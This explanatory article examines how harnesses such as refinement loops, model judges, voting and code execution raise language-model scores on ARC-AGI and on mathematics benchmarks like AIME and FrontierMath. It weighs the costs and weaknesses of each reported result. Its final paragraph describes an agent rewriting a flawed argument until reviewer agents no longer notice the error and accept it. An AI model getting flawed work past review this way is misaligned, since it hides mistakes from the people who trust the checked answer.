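Having a model apply written instructions is also less reliable than running code. Suppose a model applies correct instructions to a grid without error 90% of the time. The instructions would then pass all three demonstration pairs only 73% of the time, and would pass and also give the right test grid 66% of the time. A correct Python function would do both every time. Vague instructions might also pass if a capable model guesses what they were meant to say, but another call might then interpret them differently on the test grid. Berman saw many failures of this general kind in the reasoning of Grok-4 and similar models.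 For example, they would claim that an object was symmetrical when it plainly wasn't, and failed to recognize the mistake when he corrected them.

ARC Prize had raised a related objection in its analysis of the o3 preview, which it guessed was searching through solutions written in ordinary language. Software cannot execute such solutions directly, so another model has to evaluate them, and that evaluation may fail on unfamiliar problems. Berman's harness avoids part of this problem by having the subagent produce a grid from the instructions rather than judge whether they are good. The grid can be compared exactly with the known output, so errors can occur only when the subagent turns the instructions into a grid.

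Trelis reports in *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* that the English approach was not possible with models weaker than Grok-4.

Berman's harness, which has the model write instructions in English, scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2. Pang's, which has the same model write Python programs, scored 77.1% and 26.0%, a difference of two or three tasks on the first test and about four on the second. Because these gaps are small and Berman's harness could try up to 40 candidates per task while Pang's could try only ten, the scores are poor evidence that English is the better language for these puzzles. They do show that a harness can work with a less reliable check, provided the model can follow its own instructions most of the time.

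### The gains and what they cost

All four systems used the demonstration pairs to decide which candidates to keep. The last column of the table shows each gain divided by the share of tasks the model missed on its own.

| System | Model | Test | Model alone | With harness | Gain in points | Gain as share of missed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | GPT-4o | ARC-AGI-1 | 5% | 43% | 38 | 40% |
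| Berman (2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | ARC-AGI-1 | 14% | 53.6% | 39.6 | 46% |
| Pang | Grok-4 | ARC-AGI-1 | 66.7% | 77.1% | 10.4 | 31% |
| Berman (2025) | Grok-4 | ARC-AGI-1 | 66.7% | 79.6% | 12.9 | 39% |
| Pang | Grok-4 | ARC-AGI-2 | 16.0% | 26.0% | 10.0 | 12% |
| Berman (2025) | Grok-4 | ARC-AGI-2 | 16.0% | 29.4% | 13.4 | 16% |

The Grok-4 rows are slightly uncertain. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* gives Grok-4's own ARC-AGI-1 score as about 68%, which would make both gains about a point smaller. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, describes Berman's second system as a combination of models from five companies. The table follows Berman's own account, which names only Grok-4.

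The gains on ARC-AGI-1 fell from nearly 40 points with GPT-4o to just over ten with Grok-4, largely because Grok-4 alone left far fewer tasks unsolved. As a share of those unsolved tasks, the gains fell much less. Grok-4 also reasons at length before it answers, so it may already do some of the exploring and correcting that the harness had to organise for GPT-4o. On ARC-AGI-2, Grok-4 alone missed 84% of the tasks, and the same two harnesses solved only about one in seven of those.

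The cost of the two older systems is less certain than later papers suggest. Moghe and Chin put Greenblatt's system at around $400 per task and Berman's first at about $29. Pang's write-up gives the same estimates and shows the arithmetic. For Greenblatt's system, he multiplied $0.05, the price of running plain GPT-4o on one task, by 8,000 programs. For Berman's, he multiplied $0.058, the price of running a Claude model with the same prices as Berman's, by 500 programs. But Greenblatt's run that scored 43% used 2,048 programs, which would cost about $100 per task by the same method.

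Even $100 is probably too high. The leaderboard's $10,000 limit covered 500 tasks, an average of $20 each, and Berman says he stayed within the rules. Multiplying by the number of programs also overstates the cost, because Greenblatt asked for many programs in a single call, so he did not pay for the long prompt each time, and Berman's harness stopped as soon as a program fitted every pair. But these figures exclude development costs. Greenblatt put his spending at around $40,000, much of it on inefficient trial runs.

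Cost figures for the later systems are more reliable. On ARC-AGI-1, Pang's system cost $2.56 per task and Berman's cost $8.42, while Grok-4 alone cost about $1. Pang's system scored ten points higher than Grok-4 alone at roughly two and a half times the cost. Berman's scored another two or three points higher, at more than three times the cost of Pang's. On ARC-AGI-2, Kellogg lists the cost of Pang's system as $3.97 per task.

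Newer models have outscored both systems without an outside harness. ARC Prize's *Grok 4.6* (2026) reports that xAI's August 2026 model scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at $0.30 per task and, at a higher reasoning effort, 67.1% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.76 per task.

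## How did refinement loops and judges raise scores on ARC-AGI-2?

Even with Berman's and Pang's harnesses, Grok-4 solved less than 30% of ARC-AGI-2. By February 2026, ARC Prize had verified scores of 54% for a newer harness from Poetiq, a startup, and 72.9% for another by Land, who works alone. Poetiq's harness has the model use its extra attempts to revise failed solutions. Land's has three models make separate attempts, then passes them all to judges, which are models that compare several candidates and choose which to submit.

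### Poetiq's refinement loop

According to Tom's Guide's *This tiny AI startup just crushed Google's Gemini 3*, Poetiq sums up its loop as generate, critique, refine and verify. Gemini 3 Pro writes a program for the task, and the harness runs it on the demonstration pairs. The model gets feedback on the errors and writes a new version. Anyone can use the public code in Poetiq's *SOTA Reasoning on ARC-AGI* (2025) to reproduce the company's Gemini 3 results on the public tasks.

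Suppose the model's first program for the invented falling task turns the grid over. It passes pair 1, but on pair 2 it leaves the 3 in the middle row. Given that error, the model might try moving every coloured cell down one step, which fixes pair 2 but breaks pair 1. A third version that moves cells all the way down passes both. A fresh attempt could easily produce the first program again.

Several of these loops run in parallel. In *Procedural Refinement by LLM-driven Algorithmic Debugging for ARC-AGI-2*, Qiu, Zou and colleagues (2026) ran eight, following Poetiq. Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026) describes Poetiq's final selection as based on consensus. If five loops ended with programs that put 5 0 4 in the bottom row of the test grid and three ended with programs that put 5 0 0 there, such a harness could submit both grids as its two attempts.

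A loop gets no further feedback once its program passes every demonstration pair. The faulty function that moves only the first coloured cell passes both pairs of the falling task, so a loop that produced it would get no feedback showing the mistake. Only a comparison with the other loops could then expose it.

ARC Prize lists Poetiq's harness under "Model Refinements", its leaderboard category for harnesses. Chollet and colleagues report that the harness raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, while the cost per task rose 38-fold, from $0.81 to $31. The higher score represents about 28 more of the 120 semi-private tasks, or a third of those the model missed on its own. Berman's and Pang's harnesses had solved only 12% to 16% of the ARC-AGI-2 tasks that Grok-4 missed.

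Google also sells a mode called Deep Think, which uses more computing on each problem. On one ARC-AGI-1 task, Chollet and colleagues counted 96 reasoning tokens from Gemini 3 Pro and 138,000 from Gemini 3 Deep Think. A preview of Deep Think scored 45.1% on ARC-AGI-2 at $77.16 per task. Poetiq's harness scored nine points higher for less than half the cost. ARC Prize treats preview results as unofficial, according to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. This may be why, in December 2025, it named Claude Opus 4.5 the top verified commercial model, at 37.6%.

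Poetiq also ran the loop on Claude Opus 4.5 and reported accuracy close to that of its Gemini system at about $60 per task, roughly twice the Gemini system's cost. If that accuracy was about 54%, the loop added about 16 points to Opus 4.5's score, at more than 25 times the $2.20 per task that ARC Prize lists for the model. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) adds that Poetiq applied the method to models from OpenAI and xAI. With OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, Poetiq claims more than 40% on ARC-AGI-1 for less than a cent per task, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. These results suggest that the loop doesn't depend on one company's model, but they are Poetiq's own figures.

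Chollet and colleagues think the harnesses they have seen are each specific to one kind of problem, and that the model must already have enough knowledge of it. They expect companies to eventually build general versions into their own products.

### Twenty-nine separate attempts

Land's harness draws up to 29 candidates per test grid without showing any candidate to the others. It presents the puzzle as text or as an image, or asks for a program:

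| Form | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Image | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Code | 9 | 2 | 0 |

The text prompt gives the grids as comma-separated numbers and asks for an explanation and an answer. Land kept it short because more detailed instructions had given worse results on the hardest tasks. He had tried telling the models to identify objects first, to reason in named steps or to look for symmetry. He thinks this happens because models spend effort following the instructions, and because candidate answers reached by the same kind of reasoning tend to contain the same mistake.

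The slight distortion in the images is also deliberate. Undistorted images did worse in early trials, perhaps because the models went back to reading them cell by cell instead of looking for shapes.

The form of a candidate solution made a large difference on some tasks. On one task, which requires finding a small region and enlarging it, seven of ten image candidates were right, compared with one of eight text candidates and none of the 11 programs. On another, which requires following the edges of shapes, only programs succeeded.

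All 29 candidates ran on 130 of the 167 public test grids. On 15 of these, only one form produced a right answer: code on seven, images on six and text on two. That count probably overstates the value of mixing forms, because when right answers are rare, a single lucky candidate will sometimes make one form look like the only one suited to a task. Chance is a less likely explanation when the gap is large, such as seven right answers from ten candidates in one form and none from 11 in another.

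To save money, the harness stops after eight candidates if they agree strongly enough. It did so on 37 public test grids and got 36 right. On the other grid, a key that matches symbols to colours works in reverse, but every model applied it as before. Agreement is a good sign that a task is easy, but the models can also agree on a wrong answer when they all misread the task in the same way.

ARC Prize verified Land's score at 72.9% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2, at $38.99 per task. The same system scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at $11.40 per task. On the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, Land measured 76.1% at $19.69 per task. He attributes the higher cost of the semi-private run to unreliable access to OpenAI's servers. Even in the cheaper public run, 84% of the requests to GPT-5.2 failed, and the harness repeated them.

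The abstract of Land's paper compares the 72.9% with two "standalone" models, GPT-5.2 Pro at 54.2% and Gemini 3 Pro at 54.0%. The Gemini figure is a mistake, because the 54.0% is listed in his results table as the score of Poetiq, whose harness had raised Gemini 3 Pro from 31%. The two best standalone scores in the table are 54.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro, at $15.72 per task, and 52.9% for GPT-5.2 with X-High reasoning effort, at $1.90 per task.

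GPT-5.2 at X-High is the closest thing to a baseline, because it produced 21 of the 29 candidates and did all the judging. The harness scored 20 points higher than that model alone, at about 20 times the cost. Some of those points may have come from Gemini and Claude, so the gain does not measure what a harness can do with a single frozen model.

### Three judges and the uncommon answer

Land wanted a harness that could find a right answer even when most candidates were wrong. He reasoned that leading models could probably already solve the tasks where the most common answer was right, so on the remaining tasks the right answer is often in the minority.

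This is only partly true, because a majority vote can also solve tasks that a model usually gets wrong, provided its wrong answers are spread across many different grids. The argument works best for tasks on which models apply the same wrong rule.

He first tried a judge that scored each candidate's reasoning for logical consistency. This judge failed because a wrong rule can follow logically from the demonstration pairs. A second judge looked for ideas that recurred across candidates, which again favoured the majority.

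The final version puts the task, every candidate's reasoning or code, and every predicted grid into one prompt of 30,000 to 80,000 tokens. The prompt includes a warning that the test grid often introduces something new, and instructions to choose the two most likely answers. Three copies of GPT-5.2 judge the candidates independently. A judge's first choice earns two points and its second choice one, and the harness submits the two grids with the most points.

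On the public tasks, the judges solved a net seven more test grids than a majority vote that submitted the two most common grids among the same candidates. In all seven cases, the right answer was less common than the wrong ones. One of these tasks requires copying a pattern, or stamp, onto marked places. Twelve candidates had one wrong grid, eight had another, and only one was right. The candidates had the same stamp but differed in whether it was cut off at the edge of the grid or left out there entirely. The judges used the two permitted answers to cover both possibilities.

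Judges may also submit a grid that no candidate produced. This solved one more test grid, in which the solver has to identify rooms, read arrows and recolour neighbouring rooms. Different candidates had got different steps right, and a judge combined the correct steps.

The harness solved 128 of the 167 public test grids. A simple vote without the judges would have solved 120, or 72%, so most of the improvement over GPT-5.2 alone probably came from having many varied candidates. The judges were still good value, since they added eight grids for only 13% of the cost.

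Better judging could have raised the score further. The harness had at least one correct candidate for 144 test grids, but it submitted two wrong answers for 17 of them. In one task, water flows downward in the demonstration pairs, and the test grid adds walls that block it. A few candidates handled the walls correctly, but the judges dismissed them as outliers. The prompt doesn't call for unusual answers, and a judge reading the same demonstration pairs can make the same wrong assumption that led to the incorrect candidates.

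Seven test grids from one run are modest evidence. Land had also used the public tasks to tune the system, and he made the comparison with voting afterwards. The three judges see the candidates in the same order, so they may share any bias toward candidates near the beginning or end of a long prompt. Land did not test whether one judge would do as well, or whether judges need to see the reasoning. Each full run cost about $2,400.

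### Does revising a solution help or hurt?

Land also claims in his abstract that iterative refinement consistently makes candidates less varied and lowers scores. If so, Poetiq's loop would be a poor use of computing, but Land's evidence consists of observations about two designs he abandoned. In one, a model wrote hints for a second call that solved the task. The other split the work into identifying objects, identifying the change and then solving. In both, he found that the first step narrowed the range of ideas in the next.

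Neither design closely resembles Poetiq's loop. A hint is untested, so it can send every later attempt in the wrong direction. Poetiq's model revises a program after a test run has shown exactly where it fails, and parallel loops keep one bad start from affecting every attempt. Land gives no scores for the abandoned designs. He lists a comparison of independent attempts and successive revisions, using equal compute, among the experiments he could not afford.

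His own system also used revision. In the public run, the models that wrote code could execute it, inspect the results and rewrite it before answering. OpenAI's no-retention mode, which ARC Prize used for the semi-private run, does not allow this, so those models had to write their programs without testing or revising them. The verified score was about three points lower than the public one. The loss of revision may have contributed, but the two runs also used different tasks, and many requests failed.

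Qiu and colleagues tested revision on ARC-AGI-2 with a method called Abduction-Based Procedural Refinement (ABPR), which gives the model more than a list of wrong cells. The model writes its rule in Prolog, a language whose programs consist of logical statements. Running a program means trying to prove a goal by proving smaller goals. A second program records each step of the attempted proof. The model then looks for a step whose parts are right but whose conclusion is wrong, and rewrites that part of the rule.

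Take the rule that every coloured cell moves down one step, which fails on pair 1 of the falling task. Ordinary feedback would report that the 2 ended up in B2 instead of B3. A simplified proof record would look like this:

```
lands(B1, B3)           fails
    one_down(B1, B2)    succeeds
    same_cell(B2, B3)   fails
```

The record shows that the program took one correct step and then stopped. The fix is to make the rule continue from B2 to the bottom.

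Each of eight parallel runs writes one program and then revises it up to nine times. The harness chooses two answers by a vote that also takes account of how well the programs fit the demonstration pairs. On the public tasks, Qiu and colleagues obtained these scores:

| Model | First programs | Revised with ordinary feedback | Revised with proof records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.0% | 49.2% | 56.7% |
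| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.1% | 43.3% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.2, low effort | 8.3% | not reported | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.5, xHigh effort | 85.0% | not reported | 98.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8% | not reported | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.8% | not reported | 2.5% |

Revision with ordinary feedback raised both Gemini models' scores by 12 to 15 points, which is hard to reconcile with a general claim that refinement lowers scores. The comparison does not show whether revision is better than starting again, because a revised run could write ten programs while the first pass wrote one. Qiu and colleagues do not report what ten fresh programs per run would have scored.

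For the two Gemini models, ordinary feedback accounts for more than half of the total gain, although the paper attributes its gains mainly to the proof records. The records add 7.5 and 10 points, much more than the variation between repeated runs, which had a standard deviation of about one point or less.

Proof records may help partly by making up for the choice of Prolog. Qiu and colleagues did not test Python versions on ARC, but they did on puzzles where the solver fills in a missing entry in a matrix. With ordinary feedback, a Qwen model solved 39.6% of one set of these puzzles in Prolog and 81.6% in Python. Proof records raised the Prolog score to 88.6%, a gain of 49 points, but that was only seven points above Python with ordinary feedback. Proof records may therefore add less to a Python harness. ABPR's 53.3% with Gemini 3 Pro is also close to the 54% that Poetiq reached with the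 same model, although the two scores come from different sets of tasks.

The weakest models gained almost nothing, and another experiment helps explain why. Claude Sonnet 4.5, running without extended thinking, reached only 5% when it revised its own programs, but it raised the score of Gemini 3 Pro's programs from 27.9% to 42.9%. It could repair a nearly correct program but seldom wrote one itself. A refinement loop, like repeated sampling, needs a model that at least sometimes gets close to a correct answer.

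### Claims of more than 95%

The 98.3% for GPT-5.5 is one of several very high scores that outside groups reported from their own tests on the public tasks. Imbue, an AI company, reported 95.1% with Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. Its harness keeps a population of programs for each task, starting with one that returns the input unchanged. It repeatedly picks a program, favouring those with high scores, and has the model revise it. About a quarter of the time, the model instead gets three programs and combines them. The process ends after 16 rounds, or earlier if two programs score highly enough.

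Imbue tries to keep its candidate programs varied, whereas Poetiq looks for agreement. Imbue adds a revised program to the population only if it gives a different output on at least one grid, and sometimes prompts the model to reconsider the puzzle completely.

Performance on the demonstration pairs determines 90% of a program's score. A model's estimate of how well the program will apply to the test grids counts for 7%, and the remaining 3% rewards short programs with few fixed colours and numbers. These two smaller components guard against false accepts, which are programs that pass every example but fail the test. In one public task, every example has a red dividing line with a pattern on its left. One test grid has a yellow line that stops short, and another has a green line with the pattern on its right. A program that looks for a red line passes every example and fails both test grids.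 A model that reads the program alongside the test grids can detect the mismatch, much as Land's judges can.

Imbue also tried evolving rules in plain language, as Berman had done. It found no significant gain and a large increase in cost. Its published results all use code:

| Model | Model alone | With harness | Cost per task | Gain as share of missed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 12.1% | 34.0% | $2.67 | 25% |
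| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.0% | 61.4% | $2.42 | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.1% | 95.1% | $8.71 | 59% |

The 95.1% is thus a gain of seven points, or about eight tasks, over a model that had already solved most of the set. As a share of the tasks left to solve, it is the largest gain of the three. ABPR shows the same pattern. It solved 89% of the tasks that GPT-5.5 had missed at first, compared with about a third of those the Gemini models had missed. This may be because a stronger model's failures are more often near misses, which a check and a revision can fix.

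ARC Prize has not verified the 95.1% score. Imbue submitted its system for testing on the semi-private tasks, but evaluation of new community submissions was on hold. The score therefore comes only from the public tasks, and it could differ on the semi-private ones.

Confluence Labs, a research startup, announced a higher score of 97.9% at $11.77 per task, also self-reported and on the public set. Its models write programs, measure them against precise criteria and build on their earlier work over long sessions. The company has published its code, but its announcement doesn't name the models or give their scores without the harness, so it is unclear how much the harness added. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.1%, so a harness using that model would need to add 9.8 points to reach 97.9%.

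Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) shows more clearly how much a simple harness can raise scores. Its agent has the model work by writing and running code, and takes only 350 lines of Python. On the public tasks, it added 10 points to the score of GPT-5.2 at X-High and 20 to that of Claude Opus 4.5, and reached 85.3% with Claude Opus 4.6.

Models without an outside harness soon beat the verified harness scores. ARC Prize announced Land's 72.9% on 3 February 2026. Later that month, according to Imbue, an updated Gemini 3 Deep Think led the leaderboard with 84.6% on the semi-private tasks at $13.62 per task, about a third the cost of Land's system. That is the highest ARC Prize score on ARC-AGI-2 for an unaided model in the sources discussed here, but companies have since released stronger models, so the current best is probably higher.

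## How did voting and code execution raise scores on mathematics problems with a definite answer?

An AIME question has no solved examples for testing a program, but a harness can still compare the answers from many attempts or have a computer do the calculation. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first of these methods, self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over many solutions. Later that year, in *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022), a model wrote a program for each question and a Python interpreter ran it to compute the answer.

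### One counting problem, solved both ways

Six people, A to F, sit at a round table, and A and B refuse to sit next to each other. How many seatings are possible if rotations count as the same seating?

A model working in words might start from the 5! = 120 ways to seat six people at a round table. To count the seatings where A and B are neighbours, it treats them as one person, which gives 4! = 24, and doubles that because A can sit on either side of B. Subtracting these 48 seatings from 120 leaves 72 where A and B are not neighbours.

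The model will make mistakes on some attempts. If it forgets to double, it gets 96, and if it miscalculates 4! as 20, it gets 80. If ten attempts produce 72 five times, 96 three times and 80 twice, the vote returns 72, although half of the attempts were wrong.

A program can solve the same problem without the formula:

```python
from itertools import permutations

count = 0
for seats in permutations("ABCDEF"):
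    gap = abs(seats.index("A") - seats.index("B"))
    if gap not in (1, 5):     # 5 means the first and last seats
        count += 1
print(count // 6)             # six rotations of each seating
```

The program checks all 720 orders of the six people, so neither slip can occur. But the model still has to write code that treats the first and last seats as neighbours and divides the count by six, because the list contains each seating six times. If the code doesn't treat those seats as neighbours, it prints 80. If it doesn't divide, it prints 432. Python gives no error message in either case, because each version is a valid program for a different problem.

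Code therefore prevents calculation mistakes, and sometimes removes the need for a formula, but it does not correct misreadings of the question. Voting does not correct a common misreading either. If most attempts count rotations of the same seating as different seatings, the vote returns 432 whether the model works in words or in code.

Checking every case also has limits. With 20 people, the program would have to go through more than two quintillion orders, so the model would need the formula instead. Models can make mistakes in the code, too. In an example from *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct wrote a program for an AIME question but forgot the print statement, so it got no output.

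### The first results

Both teams tested their methods on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Wang and colleagues showed each model eight worked examples, sampled 40 solutions per question and submitted the most common answer. Google's PaLM-540B scored 74.4% this way, up from 56.5% with a single solution in which the model always chose the most likely next token.

Majority voting helped stronger models more. It corrected 41% of the questions that PaLM-540B had missed, but it raised the score of the much smaller UL2-20B only from 4.1% to 7.3%. That fits the theory of majority voting, because a weak model's most common answer is usually wrong.

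Gao and colleagues used Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code. They compared solutions written as programs with solutions written in words, first with one attempt per question and then with a vote among 40 attempts. They also made a harder version of the test, GSM-Hard, by replacing one number in each question with a random number of up to seven digits.

| Test | Solutions in words | Programs | Difference in points |
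|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, one attempt | 65.6% | 72.0% | 6.4 |
| GSM8K, vote of 40 | 78.0% | 80.4% | 2.4 |
| GSM-Hard, one attempt | 23.1% | 61.2% | 38.1 |

The large numbers might have hurt the solutions in words by confusing the model about what to do, as well as by making the arithmetic harder. To check, the team compared 25 of Codex's solutions to GSM-Hard questions with its solutions to the original questions. The reasoning was nearly identical in 16 cases, which suggests that arithmetic was the main cause.

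With voting, the advantage of programs on GSM8K shrank from 6.4 points to 2.4, probably because the two methods fix some of the same mistakes. Random arithmetic errors tend to produce different wrong numbers, and voting already discards most of those.

### GPT-4 with a code interpreter

In 2023, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4 that could write Python, run it, read the output and continue. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter with Code-based Self-Verification*, tested it on MATH and then added a self-check and a vote:

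| System | Score on MATH | Added points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without code | 42.2% | |
| GPT-4 Code Interpreter | 69.7% | 27.5 |
| The same, told to check its answer with code | 73.5% | 3.9 |
| The same, with a weighted vote of 16 solutions | 84.3% | 10.8 |

The 27.5-point gain overstates what code added. The team describes the Code Interpreter model as an improved version of GPT-4, so its weights may differ from GPT-4's. The 42.2% baseline is also low, since GPT-4 scored 50.4% without code when prompted for intermediate steps.

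A cleaner test used the Code Interpreter model throughout and changed only the instructions. The model scored 6.9 points higher when allowed one block of code than when forbidden to use code, and higher still when allowed unlimited code. Zhou and colleagues attribute the second gain partly to writing code in short pieces and partly to the model's ability to detect an implausible output and correct its work. With only one block, it cannot respond to what the program prints.

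The self-check required only an extra instruction to verify the answer using code. To check the solution to an equation, for example, the model could substitute it and see whether the two sides matched. If the check failed, the model revised its solution and checked again.

Asking the model to verify its solution in natural language lowered its overall score by 0.4 points and its scores in four of the seven subjects. Checking with code raised scores in all seven, though by only 0.6 points in geometry. A program's output can reveal a mistake that the model may repeat when it rereads its own argument.

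The checks also improved voting. Across five sets of sampled solutions, answers the model verified as true were right about 96% of the time on average, so the harness gave them more weight than answers with a failed or uncertain check. This weighted vote beat a plain majority vote at every number of samples tested. The last 10.8 points therefore come from voting and checking together.

The abstract reports a rise from 53.9% to 84.3%, but the lower figure is the previous best published score, which another group obtained by giving GPT-4 hints based on its earlier answers.

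### The AIME with and without Python

By 2025, developers were training models to use Python on their own. When OpenAI announced o3 and o4-mini, it said it had used reinforcement learning to teach both models how and when to use tools (OpenAI, 2025). Turning on Python for such a model changes only the software around it, but the resulting gain in score depends partly on that training.

Benchmarks usually combine the two AIME papers set each year, which makes 30 questions, worth 3.3 percentage points each. These are single-attempt scores on the 2025 papers:

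| Model | Without tools | With Python | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 88.9% | 98.4% | 9.5 |
| o4-mini | 92.7% | 99.5% | 6.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 91.8% | 97.9% | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.0% | 100% | 13.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.0% | 100% | 5.0 |

Scores were between one and a half and four questions higher with Python. Only the last two rows take both scores from one table, which Google DeepMind published with Gemini 3 Pro. The o3 score without tools comes from an earlier Google DeepMind comparison, and the o4-mini score without tools comes from a report by the news site AiNews. For gpt-oss-120b, an outside team ran the test without tools and OpenAI ran the test with them. The settings may therefore differ between the columns, and a difference of one question would be a large part of the gain for gpt-oss-120b.

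OpenAI warned against comparing its Python scores with those of models without tools, because access to a computer makes the AIME meaningfully easier. For example, a computer can solve the round-table problem by listing all 720 cases, while a contestant needs a way to avoid listing them. A higher score with Python may mean that the model used exhaustive search instead of insight.

Adding a vote left nothing to gain. With Python and a vote of eight attempts, both o3 and o4-mini scored 100%.

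Models with less training in tool use can do worse with tools. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) sorted 60 AIME questions into simple and complex for each model, and found that tools lowered frontier models' accuracy on the simple questions by 24% on average. The largest drop, 62.5%, was for Llama3.2-3B, but only three questions counted as simple for that model. A model trained to avoid pointless tool calls improved on both groups.

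*Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) found a similar problem in mathematics tasks where tools return values that the model must still combine. Most of the models tested were less accurate with the tools than without. Rewording the prompt could change the tool-assisted accuracy of one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, by up to 36 points. The result of a single comparison with and without tools may therefore depend as much on the prompt as on the tools.

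### Giving confident solutions more weight

A plain vote counts every solution equally, however sound its reasoning. Wang and colleagues tried weighting each solution by the probability the model assigned to its text, but PaLM-540B scored 74.1%, almost the same as its 74.4% with a plain vote. The model assigned about the same probability to its right and wrong solutions.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, found a more useful signal in short stretches of a solution. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The method takes the k most likely tokens, with probabilities P₁ to Pₖ, and defines confidence as

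C = −(log P₁ + log P₂ + … + log Pₖ) / k

Confidence is high when one token has nearly all the probability, because the other tokens then have very small probabilities and large negative logarithms. With k = 2, probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 give a confidence of about 2.0, and two probabilities of 0.5 give about 0.7.

In the version with the best AIME result, the harness generates 512 complete solutions and averages the confidence over the last 2,048 tokens of each. It keeps the tenth with the highest averages, about 51 solutions, and takes a vote on their answers, weighted by confidence. The models are frozen and have no tools, but the harness needs their token probabilities, so the team used open-weight models.

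| Model and contest | One solution | Plain vote of 512 | Vote of the most confident tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 76.9% | 82.3% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 71.7% | 80.1% | 80.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.1% | 69.6% | 83.9% |

For gpt-oss-120b on the AIME, the plain vote accounted for 5.2 of the 8.1 points gained. The filter added the other 2.9, which is less than one question. On the HMMT, a contest run by students at Harvard and MIT, the same filter lowered that model's score by four points. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to confident wrong answers and suggest keeping 90% of the solutions as a safer choice. But that setting loses most of the gain for DeepSeek-8B, and a user facing new questions would not know which setting was better.

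To score 99.9%, gpt-oss-120b generated 512 solutions to each of the 30 AIME questions, which took about 320 million tokens, or roughly 21,000 per solution. Another version of the method abandons a solution as soon as the model's confidence in it falls below a threshold, and stops sampling once the answers agree strongly enough. It used 84.7% fewer tokens and scored 97.9%. The abstract gives the 99.9% and the 84.7% in the same sentence, but they belong to different versions of the method.

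*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) later compared plain voting with confidence filtering at equal token budgets. With the largest budget, plain voting scored 56.9% on AIME 2025, and a filter that kept 90% of the solutions scored 56.7%. A filter that kept only the top 10% scored about 30%. Confidence evidently predicts correctness well for some models and poorly for others.

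### How much room the AIME has left

Neither method can add much to the best current models' AIME scores. GPT-5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AIME 2025* with 99.0%, which leaves a third of a question to gain. The testing company Vals AI has stopped running the exam on new models because scores have saturated. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ranks first in its final leaderboard, *AIME* (2026), from April 2026, with 98.13%.

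Some of the high scores may come from memory. In a preliminary test for *The Price of Thinking* (2026), Anthropic's Sonnet model answered two AIME 2025 questions correctly using about ten tokens each, too few for any hidden reasoning. It used 755 and 1,627 tokens on the questions in the same positions in the 2026 exam, which was too recent to be in its training data according to the documented cutoff dates. Two questions are only weak evidence, but memorised answers would raise the baseline score and leave less room for a harness to improve it.

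### Research problems and the AI co-mathematician

A harness had more room to raise scores on FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI with funding from OpenAI. Its hardest part, Tier 4, originally had 50 problems. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), whose author helped write them, says they were meant to be problems that a professional mathematician would work on or give to a very gifted graduate student. A system still has to submit a definite answer, so Epoch can mark it without reading a proof.

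*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, May 2026) reported that a harness built at Google had solved 23 of 48 Tier 4 problems, or 48%, excluding the two that Epoch had made public. Its base model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 19%, or about nine problems. A difference of 14 problems is too large to be due to chance. The harness solved three problems that no system Epoch had tested before could solve, but it failed on two that another system had solved.

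The harness organises many calls to Gemini models like a research team. A project coordinator divides the work into parallel lines of research, each with its own coordinator. These coordinators can search the literature, ask a separate agent to write and test code, or send a proof to Gemini Deep Think. The agents save all their work, including failed attempts, in shared files. Other agents review each report, and a line of research counts as finished only when every reviewer approves.

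Mathematicians normally guide the system through a chat. For the benchmark, the team removed the opening conversation, set "solve the problem" as the only goal and required an answer within 48 hours. Epoch's staff entered the problems and collected the answers, so the developers saw neither the problems nor the work in progress.

Zheng and colleagues inspected what the harness did differently on a separate set of 100 research problems. For a question about tilings, it turned the core of the problem into a logical puzzle and solved it with an existing software library, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Deep Think both attempted a purely theoretical solution. For another question, it found the exact statements of theorems in published papers. In a third, reviewers caught logical errors much like those the other models had made.

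Review can also make a wrong answer harder to detect, because an agent that cannot repair an argument may keep rewriting it until the reviewers no longer see the flaw and wrongly accept it. At other times, the agents never agree, and the reasoning gets worse with each revision.

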